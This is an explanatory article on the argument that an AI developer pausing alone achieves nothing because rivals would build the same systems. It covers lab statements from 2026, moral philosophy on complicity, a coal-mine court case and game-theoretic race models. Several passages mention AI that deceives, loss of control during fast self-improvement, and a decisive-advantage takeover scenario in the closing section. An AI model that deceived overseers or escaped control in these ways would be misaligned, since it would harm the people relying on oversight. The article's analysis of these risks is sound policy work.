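# The "Someone Else Will Build It" Argument Against Pausing AI Development Alone

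## What the argument claims and who makes it

AI companies give the "someone else will build it" argument as a reason for continuing work that they themselves consider dangerous. The argument is that if one company stopped, its rivals would soon build the same systems, so stopping alone would bring the world little or no benefit. It matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It comes up when a test result, an incident or a forecast suggests that one of their models, or its successor, could cause serious harm.

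Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads the company's research institute, made the argument in *When AI builds itself* (4 June 2026). They warned of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors, and thought it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing down. They conceded that one lab could pause immediately, but said this would accomplish much less than a joint pause. It would change "who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation they found missing. They added that everyone could end up less safe if a slowdown merely let the least cautious developers catch up.

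OpenAI had published its own position a day earlier, so it was not answering Anthropic. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI argued that democratic governments should decide the pace of AI, rather than "any one lab, company, or special interest group". This claim about authority does not depend on what rivals would do. It is also a poor objection to a company that slows only its own work, because that company decides nothing for anyone else, and a company that continues at full speed has also chosen a pace. OpenAI's leaders moved closer to Anthropic's position on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", and they wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when needed.

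Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the shortest version of the argument when the company dropped a central safety pledge in February 2026. He said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone while competitors continued (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*). Semafor's *OpenAI files for IPO amid intensifying AI race* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his counterpart at Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that a slower pace would be safer but that they could not slow down unilaterally. None of these statements was a call to stop. ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had each asked only for the option of a slowdown.

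### The premises

Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

1. If the developer stops, its rivals will continue.
2. They will soon reach the capability that it held back.
3. The outcome will be no safer than if the developer had gone on, and may be worse.
4. By stopping, the developer gives up its influence over how safely others build AI.
5. No better option is open to it, such as an agreement under which rivals stop too.

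Premises 1 and 2 together make up the replacement claim: if one developer stops, another will soon build the same thing.

Companies that are racing now may not continue if a competitor stops, because they are racing partly in response to each other. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted that the signatories, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, said no lab could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure". If they are right, some of that pressure should weaken once a leading company stops. The useful evidence for how much it would weaken is what rivals have promised and what they did when a competitor held something back.

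Testing the claim that a rival will catch up "soon" requires measuring the developer's lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. The lead should be measured for the dangerous capability in question, since a rival may trail by two months at writing code and by a year at something else. The estimate should also account for how much rivals' speed depends on copying the leader's published methods and released models. Whether the lead is short depends on what the time would be used for. Six months would help little if the safety problem needs ten years of research, but a good deal if it needs three months of repairs.

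The claim about outcomes requires comparing companies. If a developer paused, the next company in line would take the lead, and it might not be the least cautious one. Anthropic's worry about the least cautious developers therefore needs more support than the observation that someone would overtake. Outsiders should make the comparison, because every developer has reason to rate itself above its competitors. They would also have to count the danger added by the developer's own continued work, since its models can fail too and its progress spurs other developers on.

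Amodei has made the fullest case based on influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI, so in a world with many capable builders, how they build "matters enormously". Anthropic hopes for what it calls a race to the top, in which competition pushes developers towards safer practices. Evidence for this would be cases where rivals copied a safety practice, or governments took advice, because it came from a company at the frontier. Such evidence would support taking part in the industry, but to use it against a three-month pause, one would also have to know how quickly a company loses influence when it pauses.

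The remaining premise is that there is no better option. Anthropic argued that an agreement would be hard to reach because several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check the others. Training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that cheated could take the lead. Clark and Favaro did not think an agreement impossible in principle. They cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent but warned that such regimes took decades to build. Unlike the other premises, this is one that developers can help make false, so a company that relies on it should explain what it has done to bring about an agreement.

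### What follows from them

The weak conclusion is that a lone pause achieves little. It depends on the replacement claim and on the assumption that the rival's system would be about as dangerous as the developer's own. Kaplan's remark and Anthropic's sentence about the front-runner are both of this kind.

The strong conclusion is that a lone pause does harm. This requires either that the company taking over be markedly more careless or that the loss of influence do serious damage. The harm must also outweigh any benefit from the delay. Clark and Favaro's sentence about the least cautious developers suggests this conclusion, though they hedged it with an "if" and a "could". Evidence for the weak conclusion is not enough to support the strong one. For instance, a short lead shows that a pause would gain little time, but not whether the next company is worse.

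Neither conclusion establishes that continuing is permissible. A person can accept that refusing would change nothing and still think it wrong to take part, so getting from "my stopping would not help" to "I may go on" requires a moral premise about responsibility for harms that others would otherwise cause. Also, even if a complete halt by one company would be useless, the company has many other options, such as a slower schedule or heavier safeguards, and the argument as stated provides no basis for choosing among them.

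### Four kinds of pause

Much of the dispute turns on what the company would actually stop doing. The word "pause" covers at least four acts:

- Delaying a release. The model exists, and the company can go on using it internally, including to build the next one. It loses revenue and keeps its technical lead.
- Delaying a training run. The next model arrives later, while research into better methods carries on.
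- Stopping capability research. Staff no longer look for ways to make models more powerful, though they may still study safety and sell existing products.
- Closing the company. Its revenue goes, its staff disperse, and whatever influence it had goes with them.

The premise about lost influence is most plausible when a developer shuts down and least plausible when it only delays a release. An argument based on the effects of a shutdown doesn't show that a delay of a few months would cause a similar loss of influence.

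Reporters do not always distinguish between these acts. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding something back. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) described a delay until at least January in pre-training the next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of data. On the same day, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release. A rival would expect Anthropic's next model to come late after reading the first account, but might assume from the second that Anthropic already had it. Lotz also reported a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model in research on improving later ones, a very small restriction on capability research.

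Axios reported in August that the companies prefer the milder word "pacing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Pacing means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. Amodei (2026) says explicitly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

### Alone, on a condition, or together

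Any of these acts can be unilateral, conditional or coordinated. In a unilateral pause, one developer or country stops or delays capability work whatever its rivals do. In a coordinated pause, several stop together under agreed terms. According to Clark and Favaro, those terms would have to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

A conditional pause lies between the two. The developer may wait and stop only once its rivals stop, or it may stop first and announce that it will resume if they have not followed by a certain date. A developer that waits gives up nothing until the others stop, but every company can wait for the others, and then none of them stops. A developer that stops first risks part of its lead, but it decides in advance how much to risk, and it gives rivals something to respond to. Anthropic chose to wait. It said it expected to slow down or pause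 if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so, which is a forecast of its own conduct rather than a promise.

The replacement claim bears directly only on unilateral pauses. Against the others, an opponent has to argue that rivals would refuse, or would cheat.

### Company rivals and national rivals

The "someone else" may be another company or another country, and people making the argument often switch between the two meanings. A national legislature could require all the companies in its country to slow down at once, but no comparable authority governs both the United States and China.

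Amodei made the national argument on 6 December 2026. He wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that includes China. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026), he rated the chances of China joining as "very low" but thought the attempt worth making. He thought it more realistic that democracies would adopt controls, including export measures that constrain China, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party. That expectation is in tension with the premise that rivals would simply continue, since China would have its own reason to hold back.

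The national argument is a weak reply to someone who asks a single company to stop. If Anthropic paused alone, the companies best placed to take the lead would be OpenAI and Google, which are also American, so the United States would keep most of its advantage. China becomes the decisive rival only if the proposal is to stop the whole American industry. A company that fears only its domestic competitors has no reason to object to a law that binds every American company.

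### The argument before 2026

People concerned about AI risk were debating this argument before the companies took it up. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts complained that they had largely dismissed the idea of slowing AI down. She was responding in part to a list of objections by the blogger Scott Alexander. The first was the fear of losing an arms race, since a slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, and reckless developers would win.

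Grace replied that the situation might not be an arms race at all. In the standard version, two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and one who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. Each does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did; this is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace next supposed that any building carries a 50% chance of destroying everything, in which case each player loses ten units. Building alone now yields −1 on average, against 0 if neither builds. If the other player builds, joining in yields −6 and abstaining −10. Each player now does best by doing whatever the other does, which makes this an assurance game. With these payoffs, the arms race returns if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and above 90% each player does better by not building, whatever the other does. Grace said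 the numbers were made up, but they show that having a rival does not by itself make racing rational, because the answer also depends on how dangerous the technology is.

Another model by Grace bears on the premise about influence. Grace assumes that AI built without adequate safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future, that the rival spends nothing on safety, and that half of a developer's safety work carries over to the rival. A developer that puts all its effort into safety cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero. With the other values Grace chose, this is still the best strategy, because it brings the rival halfway to full safety. In this model, a developer can lose the race and still have considerable influence over how it ends. The result is sensitive to the inputs, especially the assumption that half of the safety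 work carries over.

Grace also suspected that people tend to treat finite quantities as either zero or infinite, and so count a delay that cannot last forever as no delay. Anyone making the replacement claim risks this mistake when they say "they would get there anyway" instead of estimating when.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. The letter proposed a coordinated pause, so the objection that someone else would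 carry on applied only to developers who stayed outside it. No leading developer announced a pause in response.

In September 2026, Amodei described a different objection he had had to the idea. Pausing "made little sense back then", he wrote, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so researchers could learn little from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Because he grants that the time would be valuable, he has to rest much more of the case against stopping alone on what rivals would do with it.

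## Moral philosophy: does it matter that someone else would do it?

Philosophers were debating whether "my stopping would not help" implies "I may go on" decades before AI companies made that argument. Their usual example was weapons research. They disagree mainly over consequentialism, the view that an act's rightness depends only on how its results compare with those of the alternatives. If the results are the same either way, a consequentialist sees no reason to refuse. Others hold that doing a wrong oneself matters even if it would happen anyway.

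### Glover's weapons scientist

The standard discussion is "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975) by the British philosopher Jonathan Glover, which also exists in an authorised Polish translation, Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*. The main case is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better without such research but adds, correctly, that someone else will do it otherwise. Glover noticed how much this excuse would cover. Somebody will always be willing to work as a hired killer or to run the gas chamber at Belsen, so whoever takes the job can say the same. Few people would accept that, yet the excuse is hard to refute for anyone who decides moral questions by consequences. (How readily people act on it is a separate matter, which experimenters have studied.)

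Glover thought the obvious retort, "what if everyone did that?", was useless here. A fair version must include the relevant facts, something like "what if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally able one would take it otherwise?" The answer is still that it would make no difference. Versions that leave out what others will do can lead to terrible decisions. A country in a balance of terror might conclude that it ought to disarm, and its enemies might then destroy it because it alone had disarmed.

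Glover's own reply was that "someone else will do it" shows only that the weapons work would get done, and the scientist's choice also has side effects. A scientist who declines can look for more useful research, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Colleagues may also take notice when someone refuses on principle, but not when an unsuccessful applicant grumbles about the job market. Someone who takes the job intending to work as slowly as possible will have to keep up a pretence for years, and the dishonesty may spread to other parts of their life.

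Glover called self-reinforcing side effects "spirals". In a spiral, the number of people who do something affects how many others do it, as when falling demand for a currency destroys confidence in it and so reduces demand further. A developer's refusal could help to start a spiral. But people usually can't tell where a spiral begins or how fast it will go, so developers who hope their pause will set one off and developers who assume it won't are both guessing.

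Glover separated the claim that an act makes no difference from the claim that it makes only a small one. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. They later have moral doubts, so on the next raid each bandit takes one bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so no bandit has noticeably harmed anyone, but the village goes just as hungry. Glover concluded that where harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it. Under this principle of divisibility, a developer cannot excuse its contribution to a shared danger by saying it is small. The principle does not rebut the argument when another developer would fully replace the one that stops, because the total harm is then the same.

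Glover accepted the excuse where there were no side effects. He imagined a scientist with no influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work, who he thought might be right to take the job. He added, with some irony, that it may be better not to publicise the cases in which the excuse succeeds. The worry, according to the course notes in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is that people would use specious versions of it to rationalise terrible behaviour. AI companies, however, have made the argument in public. A company that announces that stopping alone is pointless gives its rivals the same excuse, which it should count as a side effect.

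### Williams's George

Many readers will feel that Glover's scientist should refuse even if taking the job would have better consequences. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of that feeling in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). God and the Good Life's *Bernard Williams, "Against Utilitarianism"*, a teaching text, retells his case of George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he is opposed to chemical warfare. The older man replies that he is not keen on it either, but that the job will not disappear if George turns it down. In Williams's original, the job would probably go to a rival who would pursue the research more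 zealously.

A utilitarian, meaning a consequentialist who counts only people's welfare, would tell George to accept because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this left out what matters most about George, who has built his life partly around such convictions. He argued that telling George to drop them whenever other people's choices change which option has the best consequences is an attack on his integrity, meaning what makes him one whole person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* traces this concern through much of his work, in which he asks how moral theory can avoid alienating people from their deepest values.

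Glover discussed Williams's view together with what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who urged ordinary people to take no part in lies, even if the lies went on to rule the world. Glover objected that when someone refuses to take part in a wrong to preserve their own integrity, other people usually suffer for it. In another of Williams's cases, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captured Indians, and they tell a visitor that if he shoots one, they will free the rest. If he refuses for the sake of his own integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Glover could admire someone who could not bring himself to pull the trigger, but he did not think that this made the refusal right. He also doubted that a strong moral feeling is always worth obeying, since an atheist with a churchgoing childhood may feel guilty for staying in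 bed on a Sunday.

Glover's answer is convincing when a refusal will certainly cost lives. It is weaker in George's case, because nobody knows how much faster the zealous rival would work or whether the work would ever lead to a weapon anyone uses. An AI developer's claim that its rivals would do worse is closer to George's position than to the visitor's.

Williams's argument is also difficult to apply to a company, which has no conscience or life story. Its individual researchers have both, and one who believes that the next model should not exist is in much the same position as George. Most leaders of these companies are in a different position, because they want to build advanced AI even though they fear some of its effects. For them, a pause would not usually be a refusal to do something they reject outright.

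### Parfit on harms that people cause together

Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Each shooter can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, used this case against the assumption that only the effects of one's own act can make it wrong. If that assumption were true, neither shooter would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit proposed instead that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. On this view, two AI companies cannot both excuse their part in a catastrophe by arguing that the other would have caused it anyway.

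The principle needs limits, or it would make almost everyone guilty. Parfit said that the group who cause a harm is the smallest group such that the harm would not have happened if they had all acted differently. The two shooters form such a group, which excludes uninvolved people such as Fred Astaire, Parfit's example. Parfit also allowed that a person may do something deadly when the death is already certain. Suppose X has poisoned a man, who will die in pain within minutes. Y can save someone else by an act that will also kill the man at once, painlessly. Parfit thought Y should do it.

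Y's case is probably the best model for a conscientious developer's defence, which is that the danger is coming anyway and that taking part lets the company protect people it could not otherwise help. But Y knows that the poisoned man is dying and had no part in the poisoning, whereas a company whose own progress spurs its rivals on is helping to drive the race and can't be as sure that the danger would come without it.

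Parfit gave a further reason not to dismiss a pause as too small to matter. People often ignore very small chances, which may be sensible if at most one person could die, but a nuclear engineer should not ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. Similarly, a pause that slightly lowers the chance of a global disaster could be worth a great deal. But avoiding a small chance that the pause would put a reckless company in front could also be worth a great deal, so this point favours neither side until someone estimates both chances.

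Parfit himself made the best objection to his appeal to groups. In *What We Together Do*, a rough, unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) decided that "the mistake was mine" and that one never needs to appeal to what people do together. It is enough to ask what each person had reason to believe when acting. If neither shooter knew about the other, each attempted murder and acted wrongly for that reason. If they had agreed to shoot, each made it likelier that the other would. The case is harder if they had no agreement and each was certain that the other would fire. Parfit then no longer had a straightforward objection based on consequences, and he turned to their motives. His later view therefore makes it harder to object to a developer that is certain of being replaced, but this does not apply to one that is only fairly confident.

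In the same draft, Parfit compared outcomes to heights on a map. People are in a "flat valley" when changing course alone would make no difference but everyone changing together would make things better. Someone who cares about results should change course there if there is even a slight chance that enough others will too, because trying does no harm. On a "lower peak", changing course alone makes things worse, so each person has to predict what the others will do. Parfit warned that people are on a lower peak, not in a flat valley, if changing course alone makes things even slightly worse.

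Jared Kaplan's remark that stopping alone would not help anyone describes a case where a lone pause makes no difference. In that case, Parfit's reasoning favours stopping, as long as doing so sacrifices nothing of moral importance. To justify continuing, an AI company needs the stronger conclusion that a lone pause does harm.

### Replacement and addition

George's story has only one vacancy, so if he takes the job, the zealous rival cannot. The argument for continuing AI development depends heavily on this feature, as some made-up figures show.

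Suppose that only one company will build a certain system. If the developer builds it, the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If a rival builds it instead, the risk is 15%. Let s be the chance that a rival steps in when the developer stops, and suppose there is no risk if nobody builds. Stopping then carries a risk of s × 15%, which is worse than continuing only if

s × 15% > 10%, or s > 2/3.

Stopping raises the risk from 10% to 15% if a rival is certain to step in, but lowers it to 7.5% if the chance is one half. Stopping increases the risk only when the chance that a rival steps in exceeds the developer's own risk divided by the rival's. If the rival is twice as dangerous, that threshold is one half. If the rival is equally careful, the threshold is 1, which the chance cannot exceed, so stopping never increases the risk. A developer that uses this argument therefore has to defend its estimates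 of how likely replacement is and how much more dangerous the replacement would be.

Now suppose that the rival is building anyway. If the developer stops, the risk is the rival's 15%. If it continues, there are two systems that could fail, and if the risks are independent the chance that at least one does is

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5%.

Continuing adds 8.5 percentage points to the total risk. This is true even though the rival is more dangerous, because the developer's system does not replace the rival's. The figure assumes that the two systems fail independently, which is a strong assumption, since two companies using similar methods could run into the same flaw. If the developer's system would fail only when the rival's also fails, the total risk stays at 15%, so continuing neither increases nor reduces it.

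Reality may lie between these two cases. Let q be the chance that the rival builds even if the developer continues, and suppose the rival will certainly build if the developer stops. If the risks are independent, continuing carries a total risk of 10% + 13.5% × q. Stopping is worse only if this total is below 15%, so q must be below about 37%. Leading AI companies already train competing models at the same time, so q is likely to be far higher for them.

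A developer can answer in two ways. It can argue that its work makes the rival's system safer, for example because the rival copies its safety methods. With both companies building, continuing would lower the overall risk only if the developer's presence cut the rival's risk by nearly two thirds, from 15% to below about 5.6%. That is a large reduction to expect from influence, though a smaller one would be enough if the developer's own system were safer than assumed here. The developer can also argue that only the first system to reach some level of capability matters, because whoever has it can prevent or contain the later ones. There would then be a single vacancy again. People on either side of the November 2026 dispute over stopping alone need to say whether they accept this claim about how AI will develop.

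### How a court treated the excuse

Australian judges have had to decide whether a similar excuse justified a coal mine. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), a mining company appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales against the state's refusal of an open-cut mine near Gloucester. The company planned to extract 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, mostly for making steel. Producing and burning the coal would release greenhouse gases equivalent to at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

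The company argued that these emissions would occur whether or not the mine went ahead. Its expert predicted that if Australian mines did not meet the demand, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that emissions could rise, because Australian mines work to higher environmental standards than many others. Lawyers call the first claim market substitution and the second carbon leakage. These closely resemble the claims that a unilateral AI pause achieves nothing and that it does harm.

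Brian Preston, the court's chief judge, rejected both arguments. On leakage, he found that the company had not substantiated the risk. Experts agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand, so production was unlikely to move abroad. On substitution, he found it was not certain that another country would open a new mine in place of this one. India was taxing coal and expanding renewable energy, and developing countries might follow Australia's lead in refusing new mines. Whether foreign coal could replace the lost supply would also depend on demand and prices, and he would not assume that it would without evidence about them.

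So the company, in effect, had to prove that someone else would dig up the coal if it did not. Preston drew support from a 2017 American case, *WildEarth Guardians v US Bureau of Land Management*, in which a federal agency had assumed that other suppliers would make up for all the coal it declined to lease. The appeals court found nothing in the agency's record to support this assumption and thought it contradicted basic supply and demand. When a supplier drops out, prices may rise and buyers may use less, so other suppliers may replace only part of its output.

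In the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, Preston also found the logic flawed, writing that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical alternative might cause it too. This is close to the view that one's own wrong counts whatever others do, but he contrasted an uncertain alternative with a mine whose effects were definite. A consequentialist could agree with him and still ask what to do when replacement is certain.

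The finding that other Australian mines could meet the demand defeats the claim that production would move to dirtier mines abroad. But it also helps the company's side, because steelmakers might then burn much the same amount of coal without the new mine. That is hard to reconcile with Preston's view that refusing the mine would prevent a meaningful amount of emissions.

Preston treated the mine's emissions as a further reason to refuse it, but he would have refused it for its planning, visual and social effects alone. In a paper on *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*, the barrister Josie Walker (2019) stressed that the court was itself deciding on the merits whether to approve the mine, not judicially reviewing someone else's decision. The ruling nevertheless had some influence. According to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*, the state's Independent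 Planning Commission rejected the large Bylong coal project in September 2019 on similar climate grounds.

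## Game theory: prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt or something else?

The moral arguments mostly treated the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival's decision may depend on what it expects the developer to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions. People who say that AI companies cannot escape a race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. Grace's made-up payoffs have already shown that a race can be a different game if the technology is dangerous enough.

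### One example, three games

Two developers each choose whether to pause or continue. If both pause, each gets 6. If one continues alone and nothing goes wrong, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both continue and nothing goes wrong, each gets 5. If there is a catastrophe, both get −20, whoever caused it. The figures are invented and stand for everything a developer cares about, including money, influence and staying alive.

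Let p1 be the risk of catastrophe when one developer continues, and p2 the risk when both do. The average payoffs are then:

- continuing alone: 10 − 30 × p1
- pausing alone: 2 − 22 × p1
- both continuing: 5 − 25 × p2

| Risks | Both pause | Continue alone | Pause alone | Both continue | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 = 5%, p2 = 10% | 6 | 8.5 | 0.9 | 2.5 | Continue, whatever the rival does |
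| p1 = 20%, p2 = 25% | 6 | 4 | −2.4 | −1.25 | Do what the rival does |
| p1 = 20%, p2 = 40% | 6 | 4 | −2.4 | −5 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

At the lowest risks, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by continuing, whether its rival pauses (8.5 against 6) or continues (2.5 against 0.9), so both continue and get 2.5 instead of the 6 they would get if both paused.

When p1 is 20% and p2 is 25%, the game is an assurance game like Grace's. Its other name, stag hunt, comes from hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Pausing now pays if the rival pauses (6 against 4), and continuing pays if the rival continues (−1.25 against −2.4). Both pausing and both continuing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing course alone. If q is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is better when

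6q − 2.4(1 − q) > 4q − 1.25(1 − q),

which is true when q is above about 37%. A developer can therefore have good reason to pause even if it thinks its rival will probably continue.

If p2 rises to 40%, the developer does best by pausing even if its rival is certain to continue, because continuing too would lower the developer's own payoff from −2.4 to −5. In that case, the developer would have no reason to continue even if the replacement claim were entirely true.

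The payoffs are the same in all three rows, so only the developers' beliefs about risk determine which game they are playing. With these payoffs, a developer gains by breaking a mutual pause only if p1 is below 13.3%. It gains by joining a rival that is already racing only if p2 is below 12% + 0.88 × p1. These two conditions also allow a fourth game, chicken, in which each developer wants to do the opposite of the other. For example, if p1 is 10% and p2 is 30%, continuing alone yields 7, pausing alone −0.2 and racing together −2.5, so a developer that expects its rival to build AI anyway does better by pausing.

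Calling the AI race a prisoner's dilemma therefore implies an estimate of the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, gives a general form of the first condition. Let W be how much better winning is than nobody building, and D how much worse catastrophe is. A mutual pause is stable if the risk is above W / (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and the post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more. One commenter replied that the people in charge might value winning very highly, since superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. If they want to win as much as they fear catastrophe, the threshold is 50%, so people who agree about the risk can still disagree about which game they are in.

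### When the two sides disagree about the danger

One developer's optimism is enough to start a race that the other expects to end badly. Suppose a cautious developer believes the middle row of the table and an optimistic one believes the top row. The optimist will continue whatever the other does. If the cautious developer knows this, it will continue too, because it prefers −1.25 to −2.4.

Both would still prefer a mutual pause, but they would need different things from an agreement. The cautious developer would keep to it as long as it could see that its rival was complying. The optimist would gain 2.5 by cheating, so the agreement would need a good chance of detecting cheating and a penalty larger than that gain.

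Two cautious developers can also end up racing. Each will pause only if it thinks the other is at least 37% likely to pause. If each thinks the other is more than 63% likely to be an optimist, both will continue, and each will take the other's decision to continue as proof that it was right about the other. This mistake is more likely if a developer keeps its fears private.

If the cautious developer believes the bottom row instead, it pauses while the optimist races ahead. Opponents of unilateral pauses warn about this outcome, but by the cautious developer's own estimates, pausing is still its best option.

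### What moves a race from one game to another

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, worked out where the prisoner's dilemma ends for two countries. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first country to build it gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates by neglecting safety, both bear an expected cost c. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of finishing first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

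(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

A country gains x(A − B) by accelerating while its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2, and the race becomes a stag hunt if c is more than 2.

In this model, pausing is never the best response to a rival that accelerates. The model assumes that c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so joining in adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among the model's simplifications, but relaxing it can change the result. In the example above, with p1 at 20%, pausing becomes the best response to an accelerating rival once the second country's acceleration adds about ten percentage points of risk.

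Companies can also change the payoffs. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, all then at OpenAI, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. They named five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate:

- high trust between developers
- large shared gains if all of them cooperate
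- small losses for a developer that cooperates when others do not
- small gains for a developer that takes advantage of others' cooperation
- large shared losses if nobody cooperates

Changing one payoff at a time shows how much such conditions can matter. In the top row of the table, reducing the prize for continuing alone from 10 to 7 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, because the expected payoff for continuing alone falls from 8.5 to 5.65. In the middle row, raising the lone pauser's payoff from 2 to 3 lowers the trust a developer needs to pause from 37% to 15%. Governments or customers could make such changes, for instance by guaranteeing contracts to a developer that stops for safety reasons.

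Askell and colleagues also questioned how much finishing first is worth. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research, know more about the market and face clearer regulation, and some studies of other industries have found that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case companies compete to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular point. They would still have a reason to hurry, but falling behind for a few months would not be decisive.

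### Why more rivals and more knowledge can raise the risk

The models so far offer a choice between two actions, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability, a random number between zero and some maximum. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level. Teams also have a level of "enmity", from 0, when they do not mind losing, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

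A team that slightly reduces its precautions is more likely to win, but it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. With more teams in the race, each is less likely to win, so this added risk is smaller, while the gain from reducing precautions stays the same. Each team therefore takes fewer precautions.

The formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2:

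| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can use it to judge when skipping precautions will help them win. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so a close race is very dangerous. A team that knows nothing about its position in the race cannot adjust its precautions in this way.

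Neither result always holds. When capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams can reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams may be safer knowing everyone's capability than knowing only their own.

If one of five teams in the model pauses alone and nobody knows anyone's capability, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50%. Nobody takes the missing team's place, because the other four were racing already. This supports the idea that an extra developer usually adds danger instead of replacing danger that another developer would have caused. But the teams in the model differ only in capability, so it can't be used to test Anthropic's worry that the careful developer would drop out and leave the careless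 ones.

Developers under an agreement need to see one another's progress to know that nobody is cheating, but if the agreement collapses, the same information could make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledged that secrecy, on the other hand, makes it harder to build trust.

### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if the assumptions behind the case for a national AI race are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the state in front. One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond humans at nearly every mental task, would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, understand this and care most about their own survival.

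A rival that saw such an advantage coming would have strong reason to steal the leader's models or attack its data centres before the project was finished. Successful theft would remove much of the lead, while security good enough to prevent theft would make an attack more tempting. The advantage would also probably be decisive only if AI improved extremely fast, which is when developers would find it hardest to keep control. If they did keep control, the few people in charge of a system that could defeat any army would hold the same power over their own country, so an American project to protect democracy could end up destroying it.

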